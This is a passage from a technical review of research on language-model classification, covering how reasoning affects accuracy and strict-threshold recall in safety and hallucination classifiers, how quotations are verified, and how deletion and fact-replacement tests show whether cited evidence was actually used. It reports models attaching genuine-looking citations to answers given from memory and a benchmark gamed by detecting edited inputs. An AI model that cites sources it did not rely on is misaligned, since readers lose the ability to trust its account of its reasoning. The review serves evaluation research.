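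The theory explains the clinical losses less well. Its formulas give the number of solved examples a model needs, but Wu and colleagues gave their models none. It also assumes that the steps are known in advance and that the best choice at each step leads to the best final answer. A model reading a patient's record has to decide which facts matter, and one outdated diagnosis can introduce errors into every later step. The theory even predicts that showing the steps helps more when they are noisier, because errors average out over many examples, but a model that writes a single rationale can't average out its errors this way.

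### Built-in reasoning and newer models

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step can affect accuracy differently from using a model that its developer trained to reason. In the clinical study, Wu and colleagues tested eight Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning on and off. When the prompt asked only for the answer, all eight scored about 2 to 6 points higher with built-in reasoning on. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 40.0 with it and 33.9 without. Adding the instruction to reason step by step lowered most of these scores. So the study's title describes a failure of the instruction more than of reasoning in general.

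*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found a similar split. Built-in reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, and GPT-5 improved with more reasoning, but by less each time. Prompting Llama 3.1 to reason lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. On a separate test set, however, reasoning raised the base Llama model's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3%.

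Reasoning also helped several newer models on a difficult classification task. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models sorted astronomical alerts into five classes. Claude Opus 4.7 got 60.6% right with reasoning on and 48.9% with it off. GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model also gained at least 7 points. Direct answers were wrong about half the time, which left far more room for improvement than in Guo and colleagues' sentiment task, where every large model already scored about 94 or more.

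*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports separate results for logical reasoning and reading comprehension on the US law school admission test. Across 1,037 questions, reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 95.5% to 98.8% and Claude Opus 4's from 95.4% to 97.9%. Claude gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning and only 0.2 on reading comprehension, while GPT-5 gained 3.8 and 2.7. Claude's results match the early finding that reasoning mainly helps with logic, but GPT-5's suggest that it can help with reading too. With scores this close to 100%, small differences between the sections are hard to interpret.

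On commonsense questions, *BrainBench* (2026) found that reasoning raised overall scores by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models gained more than 25 points on questions about what a speaker really means, but reasoning lowered scores in several other categories. The paper suggests that in those cases reasoning led the models to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

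Two tests of routine labeling found little benefit from reasoning. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with reasoning, against the best models without built-in reasoning on five specialist datasets. Most differences were small, and only one of four sets of comparisons produced any statistically significant ones, on two datasets. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), reasoning raised accuracy on Florida records by 1.0 point for Gemini 3 Flash and 3.4 points for Qwen3 8B. The results were inconsistent across states, and the paper warns against expecting gains in one setting to appear in another.

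*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on detecting attacks hidden in prompts, and every one had a higher F1 with reasoning off. The reasoning allowance was small (1,024 tokens for Claude and Gemini, the "low" setting for GPT), so more reasoning might have helped.

The size of the gains and losses on older models therefore doesn't carry over to newer ones. But newer models follow roughly the same pattern across tasks, gaining most when a label takes several inferences and least when the instructions and the text already determine the label. A test with reasoning switched off may exaggerate the benefit, because a model trained to reason may be worse at answering directly than one trained to answer directly.

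### Accuracy at a strict threshold

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. A service that blocks unsafe messages usually can't weigh errors this way, because nearly all of its messages are safe and wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them blocks many legitimate users.

Suppose a classifier gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything at 0.5 or above. Among 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe messages, it flags 150 safe ones and 80 unsafe ones. Its *false positive rate*, the share of safe messages it flags, is 15%. Its *recall*, the share of unsafe messages it flags, is 80%. If the service can accept only ten false alarms, it has to raise the threshold until the classifier flags at most ten safe messages. If the classifier still flags 40 unsafe messages, its recall at a 1% false positive rate is 40%.

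A more accurate classifier can have lower recall at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose another classifier flags 100 safe messages and 85 unsafe ones at a threshold of 0.5, but gives 60 of those safe messages a score above 0.99. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the service has to set the threshold above nearly all of those 60, and perhaps only 14 unsafe messages score higher still. Recall is then 14%, although this classifier produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives at 0.5.

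Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found this pattern in real classifiers for safety and hallucination detection. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether an answer contradicts or goes beyond the text it was supposed to rely on. They tested ordinary models prompted to reason, models trained to reason, and models fine-tuned for each task. To turn off built-in reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the output.

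The score comes from the probabilities the model gave to the two labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe", after it was given the start of the answer field. With reasoning on, these probabilities were read after the model had finished its reasoning, so the score reflects a single sampled rationale.

The table gives averages over nine safety test sets and six hallucination test sets, weighted by size. "Recall" means recall at a 1% false positive rate.

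| Task and model | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall, reasoning | Recall, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Safety, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| Hallucination, Lynx 8B | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Hallucination, Lynx 70B | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 56.0% |
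| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

At the default threshold, the fine-tuned safety classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts when it reasoned first, but it flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the threshold was made strict enough that it flagged only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts when it reasoned first and 40.0% when it answered directly.

The gap between answering directly and reasoning first depends on how many false positives are acceptable. At a 5% false positive rate, the safety classifier still had higher recall when it answered directly (62.6%) than when it reasoned first (46.0%). Lynx 8B performed almost equally well in both modes at 5%, and better with reasoning at 15%.

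There are exceptions on both measures. DeepSeek-R1 labeled safety less accurately when it reasoned. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues point out that with reasoning, the false positive rate on this dataset was already only 2.4% at the default threshold.

### Why wrong labels become confident

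Chegini and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning after each token and asked for the label, to track how its probability changed. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. In cases that ended as false alarms, the average probability of the wrong label climbed steadily.

Some of that climb comes from how they chose the cases. A false alarm has to end above 50%, so a set of only false alarms will tend to show a rise. The overall distribution of scores is better evidence. When the fine-tuned classifier reasoned first, most of its scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong labels. When it answered directly, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong labels tended to get less extreme scores.

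Reasoning still reduced false alarms overall for an ordinary Llama 3 8B. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of those errors and wrongly flagged 63 other safe texts. But the remaining errors can get a high probability, because once a rationale has concluded that a text asks for something harmful, "unsafe" is the obvious next word. The probability then mainly measures how well the label fits the rationale, which may be wrong.

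High confidence in wrong labels is also a failure of *calibration*, the match between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives labels with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. Chegini and colleagues cite mixed findings on how reasoning affects calibration. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improves it on average, while Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models often remain overconfident and sometimes get worse as they reason more.

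Better calibration alone might not solve the threshold problem, because recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. A correction that turns every 0.99 into 0.80 leaves that order unchanged, so the same safe texts still rank above the same unsafe ones.

### Stated confidence and combined scores

A simpler way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this for safety detection with QwQ-32B. At a 1% false positive rate, stated confidence gave a recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Label probabilities from the same prompts gave 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. On three of the nine datasets, stated confidence detected no unsafe texts in either mode.

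The two kinds of score usually ranked texts in a similar order, but stated confidence is too coarse to meet a strict limit on false positives because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. If 5% of safe texts all score 95, a threshold of 95 flags too many safe texts, and any higher threshold misses every unsafe text that scored 95.

Instructions to be cautious helped somewhat. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset of chatbot prompts. Direct answers still did better overall.

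Averaging the scores from a direct answer and a reasoned one worked better than reasoning alone. On the COVID-19 questions, the combined score raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. For safety detection with Qwen2.5-32B, the combined score reached 82.2% accuracy, slightly above both modes, and 33.0% recall, compared with 24.1% for reasoning and 36.1% for direct answers. Averaging therefore recovers most, though not always all, of the recall that reasoning loses at a strict threshold, but it requires running the model twice. Averaging over several sampled rationales might also soften extreme scores, but Chegini and colleagues don't report that test.

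All of these models have at most 70 billion parameters, and the newest commercial models may behave differently. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), GPT-5 compared two business plans 120 times at a low reasoning setting and 120 times at a high one. Its scores were higher and more spread out at the high setting. More reasoning can therefore shift a current model's scores, but the test had no correct answer, so it doesn't show whether the shift brings more confident errors.

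## Does requiring quotations keep the verdict tied to the text?

Requiring a quotation lets a reader check the verdict against the text. The few tests that nearly isolate the effect of this requirement don't show that it makes verdicts more accurate, and a model can quote the text accurately and still give the wrong label.

A good quotation has to exist in the source, be relevant, support the label and leave out nothing important. Each of these conditions can fail separately. In the contract example, the correct verdict on "All copies must be destroyed" is "contradicted". A clause on governing law would exist in the contract but be irrelevant. Clause 6, the general duty to destroy, is relevant but supports "entailed". Clause 7, which allows an archival copy, supports "contradicted". But if a later clause required the recipient to destroy that copy after a year, quoting clause 7 alone would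 leave out something important. The next section covers the separate question of whether the model relied on the quotation.

### Checking that the quotation exists

A short program can do this check without a language model. The steps below combine the matching rules of Nayakanti and colleagues with those in *Verifiable by Construction*, which tested quotations from clinical guidelines.

1. Search the source for the quotation exactly as the model wrote it. If it appears, record an exact match.
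2. If not, put both texts into the same format, with lower-case letters, single spaces and one style of quotation mark and dash. Search again and record any hit as a normalized match.
3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, search for the fragments on either side. If they appear in the same order in the source, record an elided match.
4. If all of this fails, look for a near copy. Nayakanti and colleagues count a partial match when at least 60% of the quotation's content words occur in one continuous stretch of the contract.
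5. Otherwise, record the quotation as not found.

The table applies these steps to three versions of clause 7.

| Quotation | Result | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "the Recipient may retain one archival copy of the Confidential Information" | Exact match, or normalized match if the contract breaks the line partway through | None |
| "the Recipient may not retain one archival copy of the Confidential Information" | Partial match | Reverses it |
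| "the Recipient may retain ... the Confidential Information" | Elided match | Hides the limit to one copy |

The altered quotation adds "not", but it still counts as a partial match because, leaving aside small words such as "the" and "may", six of its seven words appear in one stretch of clause 7. A person should review partial matches because they can hide changes like this. The cut quotation makes clause 7 seem to let the recipient keep everything, but it passes because the remaining words are genuine and in order. Banning ellipses wouldn't prevent selective cutting, because a quotation can also stop early. For example, "The Recipient may retain one archival copy" is word for word but omits the copy's purpose.

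String matching can show that the quoted words appear in the text, but it does not compare them with the hypothesis or the label. A person or another model has to judge whether the quotations are relevant, support the label and are complete.

Many current models pass this first check. In *Verifiable by Construction*, fourteen models answered 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attached quotations to their claims. For eleven of the models, at least 94% of quotations were exact, normalized or elided matches. For the other three, all small models, the rate was 66% to 79%. In *VetScore* (2026), which tested answers to veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched exactly, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Most unmatched excerpts were faithful paraphrases or differed only in formatting, but Mistral fabricated all or part of more than 14% of its excerpts. GPT-5.4's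 score rose from 80% on exact matches to 95% when the matching rule allowed ellipses.

Language models are poor at doing this check themselves. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited page supported a legal statement. In about two-thirds of the cases where they accepted a bad citation, they wrote that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point. Some statements quoted the cited authority. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted one of these in the harder cases, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time, and a simple text search would have caught those errors.

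### Genuine quotations with missing support

A genuine quotation often supports only part of the claim it is attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, an LLM judge checked whether each claim's quotations supported every detail of it. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. The judge agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between genuine quotation and full support.

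Most of the weak quotations supported the claim's main point but left out a detail. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation didn't mention when to start. Less often, a claim overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to more patients than the guideline did.

The missing detail was usually elsewhere in the sections the model had read. When another model searched those sections for more evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Telling models to quote support for every point of a claim also helped most of them, to varying degrees.

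These percentages probably overstate the problem for labels, because a clinical sentence may contain a drug, a dose and a starting date, while the label "contradicted" makes only one claim about the contract. But the explanation given with the label can still contain details the quotation doesn't support.

Evidence is usually incomplete even when the answer is right. *DocScope* (2026) scores evidence from long documents on whether the model found the right pages, marked the right regions and extracted the right facts. Of GPT-5.4's 468 correct answers, 29% had complete evidence on all three counts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 17% and 14%. The strict requirement to mark the exact region accounts for much of the shortfall. For another 44% of Gemini's correct answers, only the marked regions fell short.

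### Accuracy and evidence on contracts

Nayakanti and colleagues studied whether a model can learn from records that contain only verdicts to give better evidence. They used ContractNLI and kept its human-marked passages out of the prompts and training, using them only for scoring. The test set pairs each of 123 contracts with the same 17 hypotheses, for 2,091 decisions. Annotators marked evidence for the 1,188 decisions labeled "entailed" or "contradicted", and span F1 is calculated only on those.

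Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was trained in two ways. Label-only training used the recorded verdicts and no quotations. In rejection sampling, Qwen and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, generated answers with reasoning and quotations. A program discarded the answers with the wrong verdict, then chose one of the remaining answers for each decision, based on how closely its quotations matched the contract. Qwen then trained on the chosen answers.

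The table shows the results for a prompt that asks for quotations. The verbatim rate here is the share of the 1,188 decisions in which every quotation appeared word for word in the contract. A decision with no quotation counts as a failure.

| System | Accuracy | Span F1 | Verbatim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 74.7% | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rejection sampling | 79.7% | 0.556 | 70.1% |
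| Qwen3.5-9B, label-only training | 89.6% | 0.564 | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 0.594 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 0.493 | 48.7% |

Both methods improved all three measures. Label-only training raised accuracy much more and took about a quarter of the computing time. The difference in span F1 between the two trained models is small enough to be noise.

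Surprisingly, training without quotations improved the quotations. They agreed better with the annotators, with precision rising from 0.830 to 0.882 and recall from 0.351 to 0.415. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that the model could already find evidence, and that getting more verdicts right led it to quote evidence for more of the 1,188 decisions. Their figures don't fit the second part of this explanation, because the share of these decisions with any quotation fell from 96.5% to 93.4%.

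Recall stayed low because annotators marked about two passages per decision, while the model usually gave one quotation. The prompt asked for evidence that was "as concise as possible", so some of the missing passages may only repeat what the model quoted, but others may contain exceptions that change the verdict. Span F1 penalizes both kinds of omission equally.

Few of the quotations were entirely made up. The matching program found all but three or four per system, so most of the inexact ones were near copies.

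Among the four systems that Nayakanti and colleagues tested without further training, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate but had the lowest verbatim rate and tied for the lowest span F1. Gemma was less accurate but had the best evidence on both measures. Across all six systems, the correlation between accuracy and span F1 was only 0.12, though six systems are too few to estimate it well. A firm that chose GPT-5.2 for its accuracy would get no quotation, or at least one that isn't word for word, in about half of the cases that need evidence.

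High accuracy doesn't require close reading. A lookup table that gives each hypothesis the same label for every contract gets 65.9% of the decisions right.

The study used one dataset, one small model and one training run per method, so another run could change how the two methods compare. ContractNLI has been public since 2021, and the models may have seen its labels and marked passages in their original training. The selection of training answers gave its highest score to word-for-word quotations, so rejection sampling directly trained the model to raise its verbatim rate, although Nayakanti and colleagues treat that rate as independent of the selection. Label-only training did not directly train the model to quote word for word, so the rise to 72.9% under that method is stronger evidence.

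### How well people agree on the evidence

Span F1 treats the annotators' passages as correct, but people often choose different ones. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) had two people highlight the smallest part of a text that supported a claim, for 186 pairs of claims and texts in Czech and Slovak. The word-overlap F1 between the two sets of highlights was only 48 out of 100. Qwen3 14B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 56 and 55 against one of the sets, so both models matched it more closely than the other human set did.

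Those scores exclude invalid outputs, such as passages that don't appear in the text. The worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave invalid output for 61.8% of the samples. If the excluded samples were harder than average, the scores are too high. Jarolím and colleagues also paired each passage with its best match in the other set and deliberately didn't penalize differences in the number of passages. Their F1 therefore measures relevance but is a poor measure of completeness.

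A model that marks words in the source instead of writing them out can't misquote. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to find the parts of research papers that answer a search query. With only 150 million parameters, it reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best language model that copied out passages. The test covered just 20 queries, each with five passages, so the gap is uncertain.

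Another measure, *citation coverage*, is the share of the supplied evidence that a model cites. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, gave models evidence from PolitiFact articles and asked for a verdict with a short justification that cited the evidence used. With sentences copied from the articles, Llama 3.3 70B reached a macro-F1 of 0.68 on two-way verdicts and cited 93% of the sentences. When the same sentences had been rewritten by a model so that each made sense on its own, macro-F1 rose to 0.74 and coverage fell to 78%.

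Higher coverage therefore doesn't mean better verdicts, and a model could reach 100% by citing everything. Sahitaj and colleagues use coverage only as a diagnostic.

Their result also shows a drawback of quoting word for word. "He took office in 2019" is an accurate quotation, but a reader who sees it alone can't tell who took office. Adding the name makes the sentence clearer, but it then no longer matches the original exactly. Sahitaj and colleagues linked each rewritten sentence to the original, so a reader can compare them.

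### Labels based on absence

Some labels have no passage to quote. Suppose the hypothesis is "The Recipient may share Confidential Information with its employees". Neither clause in the example deals with employees, so the correct label is "not mentioned" and the evidence field should be empty. A reader can confirm this label only by reading the whole contract, because it rests on the absence of a relevant clause. In the ContractNLI test set, 903 of the 2,091 decisions (43.2%) have this label, so checking quotations can't confirm the correct verdict in those cases.

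Before training, Qwen3.5-9B used "not mentioned" too rarely. It chose that label for 27.4% of all decisions and got 533 of the 903 decisions where it was correct. Label-only training raised this to 808. Rejection sampling raised it to 646. That increase accounts for all of the method's gain in accuracy, because the model got nine fewer of the other decisions right. All these figures come from the prompt that requests quotations, so they don't show whether the request made the model less likely to answer "not mentioned".

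Models sometimes quote text when they should return nothing. In the test by Recski and colleagues, 53 of the 100 passages contained nothing relevant to the query. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged it to select more text, returned nothing for only 35 passages, so it quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. The small trained model returned nothing for 60 passages.

An early method for adding citations had a similar problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a second step to add citations to sentences that lacked them. When all the documents were irrelevant, models tended to reply that they couldn't answer from the documents. The second step then often cited every document in support of that reply.

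Models also struggle to notice what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and an edited copy side by side. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the models found added text with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but scores for removed text were 56.9% lower on average. Putting a placeholder where text was missing improved the scores substantially. One proposed explanation is that language models attend to tokens, and a gap has none. A contract that never mentions employees gives the model even less information, because there is no fuller version to compare it with.

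Checking one item at a time may help. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a judge that assessed a clinical note as a whole passed it despite a missing fact, while a fact-by-fact check found the omission. For a contract, a model could go through each clause, then record the closest one and why it doesn't settle the hypothesis. A reviewer could check that reason, but string matching can't prove that the model checked every clause.

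Absence can also justify a firm "no" if the document is complete on the subject. If a hospital has a full list of a patient's drugs and warfarin isn't on it, the patient isn't taking warfarin. If the list covers only this week's prescriptions, the answer is unknown. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests this distinction by asking models to choose between a "certified negative" and "unknown", with and without the rule stated in the prompt. The choice depends on what the document covers, which may not be stated in any passage. A prompt with both labels should therefore define when silence counts as "no".

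### Tests of the quotation requirement itself

To isolate the effect of requiring quotations, a test has to keep the inputs and all other instructions the same. Few published tests of classification do this.

Early prompts changed several things at once. *Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate* (Parvez, 2024) first asked the model for an answer with evidence and an explanation, then gave it only that evidence and asked again. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, ChatGPT's accuracy was 80.7% with this method and 76.7% with plain chain of thought. The gain could have come from the second attempt or the shorter text. The format also listed the answer before the evidence and didn't require exact quotations.

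Ji and colleagues gave models a worked example of choosing relevant documents, writing a statement from each and combining the statements into an answer. In one setting, Llama 2 70B's citation recall rose from 62.7% to 70.2% and its citation precision from 58.4% to 69.8%. Both conditions asked for citations, so the comparison measures the effect of the worked reasoning.

In the ContractNLI study, untrained Qwen3.5-9B got 74.7% of decisions right with the evidence prompt and 75.3% with the verdict-only prompt. The evidence prompt asked for reasoning as well as quotations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of quotations. With the evidence prompt, the model also produced 25 outputs without a readable verdict, which counted as wrong. Excluding them, its accuracy was 75.6%, so the small difference between the prompts may be due only to formatting failures.

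The evidence prompt also puts the label before the quotations, so the quotations in the answer couldn't have affected the label. Reasoning alone also had mixed effects on ContractNLI in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026). It didn't help models that already did well, such as GPT-4o mini, and it made Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B less accurate.

The cell-typing test described earlier did isolate the effect of asking for evidence, and accuracy fell. But it tested only one specialized model, which named genes as evidence rather than quoting a passage.

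The closest test with actual quotations involved extracting facts, not assigning one label to a text. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus fill in 76 fields from Chinese test records. They ran each model on five versions of the records, with and without requiring a quotation for every value. With quotations, F1 was higher in three of the ten comparisons, lower in three and the same in four, and no change exceeded two points. All the scores without quotations were at least 0.98, which left little room for improvement.

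Requiring quotations removed some errors and may have introduced others. Without quotations, Qwen-plus recorded 65 g as the test's abort level in all five versions. The records give 65 g as a limit on the satellite part's response and state no abort level. With quotations, Qwen-plus made this error in only two versions, where it supported the wrong value with a genuine sentence containing "65 g". That sentence passed both the string check and a check of the number, and only a rule requiring the quotation to mention aborting caught the error. In one version with quotations, Qwen-plus also failed to convert four accelerations from their original units, an error it hadn't made without quotations.

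Quotation checks can miss omissions too. Wu and colleagues deliberately removed one of the three test axes from a model's output. The remaining quotations were genuine, so they passed the check. Only a comparison with the other model's output revealed the omission.

Strict checking also discards correct answers. Of the 61 values that the checks removed, 53 were correct. These were removed mostly because the model had abbreviated the quotation or left part of it out. Wu and colleagues then accepted quotations with ellipses if every fragment appeared in the source in the same order, and asked the model again about important values that still failed. These changes and a correction for rounding reduced the number of correct outputs that their strictest policy rejected from five to one.

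## Was the cited passage used, or attached afterwards?

A model can quote a genuine, relevant passage next to a label that it would have given without that passage. The output doesn't show whether the model used the passage, so researchers test this by changing the input. They delete the cited passage, replace a fact in it, or copy the model's wording into another passage. They regularly find citations that the output didn't depend on, but the share varies widely with the model, the task and the kind of edit.

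### Deleting the quoted clause

In the example contract, a model that quotes clause 7, the archival exception, and answers "contradicted" is right. If a tester deletes clause 7, only the duty to destroy remains, and the correct label becomes "entailed". A model that still answers "contradicted" didn't need clause 7, so its quotation was correct but not faithful.

DeYoung and colleagues score this kind of dependence with two measures based on the label's probability. Let *x* be the full input, *y* the label the model gave and *e* the passage it quoted.

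comprehensiveness = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *e*)

sufficiency = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *e* alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model needed the passage. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the passage alone supports the label almost as well as the full text does.

Suppose the model gives "contradicted" a probability of 0.90 on the full contract, 0.85 without clause 7 and 0.88 on clause 7 alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The clause is nearly enough to produce the full-contract probability by itself, but removing it barely lowers that probability. If the label had depended on the clause, deleting it might have cut the probability to 0.20, for a comprehensiveness of 0.70.

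The good sufficiency score may be weak evidence that the model used clause 7. If the model gives "contradicted" a probability of 0.86 from the hypothesis alone, without the contract, clause 7 added only 0.02. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of court-case classifiers, therefore normalizes sufficiency against an input with all the text masked out. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) concludes that sufficiency scores are only relative. They can rank one quotation above another, but no particular score shows that a model relied on a quotation.

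When a model reasons before answering, its score may drop after the cited passage is deleted only because it wrote a different rationale on that run. The tester should therefore compare the average of several runs with the passage to the average of several runs without it.

### Redundant evidence and unnatural inputs

A long agreement may state the archival exception in clause 7 and again in a schedule. If the tester deletes clause 7, the model can use the schedule instead, so comprehensiveness will be close to zero even if the model originally relied on clause 7.

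Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, deleted one sentence or table row at a time from documents in seven classification datasets, including ContractNLI. They checked whether the deletions with the largest effects on the prediction matched the evidence that human annotators had marked. When a single deletion could change the prediction substantially, deletion worked about as well as their own attention-based method. It did worse when the document contained duplicate evidence or when the model could answer without the document.

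*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a filter that masks parts of a page to find the region an answer depends on, then discards ambiguous cases. The filter kept 78 of 115 questions whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 11 of 30 whose fact was repeated. A test set built this way will contain too few documents with repeated evidence, where deletion is least reliable.

The edited text can also be unlike the model's usual inputs, such as a contract that jumps from clause 6 to clause 8 or, more unusual still, a single clause without its contract. The label's probability may drop just because the input is unusual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such edits give valid results only if the model's training included similarly edited inputs.

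*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this weakness by adding a component that detects edited inputs. On a dataset of medical articles, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 58.2. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a milder version of the problem, in which highlighted words could score well on faithfulness tests but still poorly indicate whether the model had used the text it was given.

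A control of equal length removes part of the difficulty. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), models decided whether a case had enough evidence to close. One version of each case lacked the grounds for its conclusion, while a control version had the same number of items. Removing the grounds lowered the closing rate by 6 percentage points for an untrained base model, to 87%, and by 7 points for Gemini, to 93%. However, a separate teacher model had chosen the grounds, so the tested models may have found other grounds.

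The fact-checking models in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) were much more cautious. Two judge models received 300 claims, each paired with evidence written for a different claim. The 9-billion-parameter judge still reached a verdict on 43 claims and matched the reference label on 27. The 27-billion-parameter judge reached a verdict on 21 and matched the label on 17.

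### Deleting what the model itself cited

The most direct tests delete evidence that the model chose. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) masked the words a model had named as important and counted how often the label flipped. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removed whole sentences. A model received a claim and a list of sentences, then returned a label (support, refute or not enough information) and the sentences it cited as justification. Deng and colleagues deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. They used only claims that the full text supported or refuted, so the right answer became "not enough information" once all the evidence was gone.

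The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept after the first deletion. A model would have kept none if every label had depended on the cited sentences.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 26% | 20% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 37% | 25% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 52% | 63% | 55% |
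| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 90% | 96% | 91% |

Redundant evidence explains part of this. On FEVER, GPT-4o mini's citations covered only 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked, so the rest were still available after the first deletion. After four rounds of deletion, the model kept 22% of its accuracy on FEVER and about 1% on SciFact. Redundancy is a weaker explanation for that 22%. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which language models have usually seen in training, so the model was probably answering from memory. Deng and colleagues also saw models keep a label and justify it by citing an unrelated sentence or none at all.

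The fine-tuned Llama was the most accurate of these models on FEVER before deletion (96.2%) and lost the least accuracy afterwards. Its training included no claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so it may have learned never to use that label. The small loss therefore may not show that the model relied on memory.

Listing evidence doesn't ensure that the verdict reflects it, even with recent models. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. On claims whose evidence conflicted, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts and had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts. The correct label, "conflicting", was available, although the judges may have considered the opposing evidence and found it weak.

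### Replacing a fact

Deleting a passage doesn't give the model a competing answer, so a model that knows the fact can still answer from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, instead made the passages contradict the model's memory. They took answers containing a number, often a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

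Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those answers still included a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

These rates depend heavily on the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years, presumably because the model is more likely to reject an implausible date. In a first version of the test, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so the model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates.

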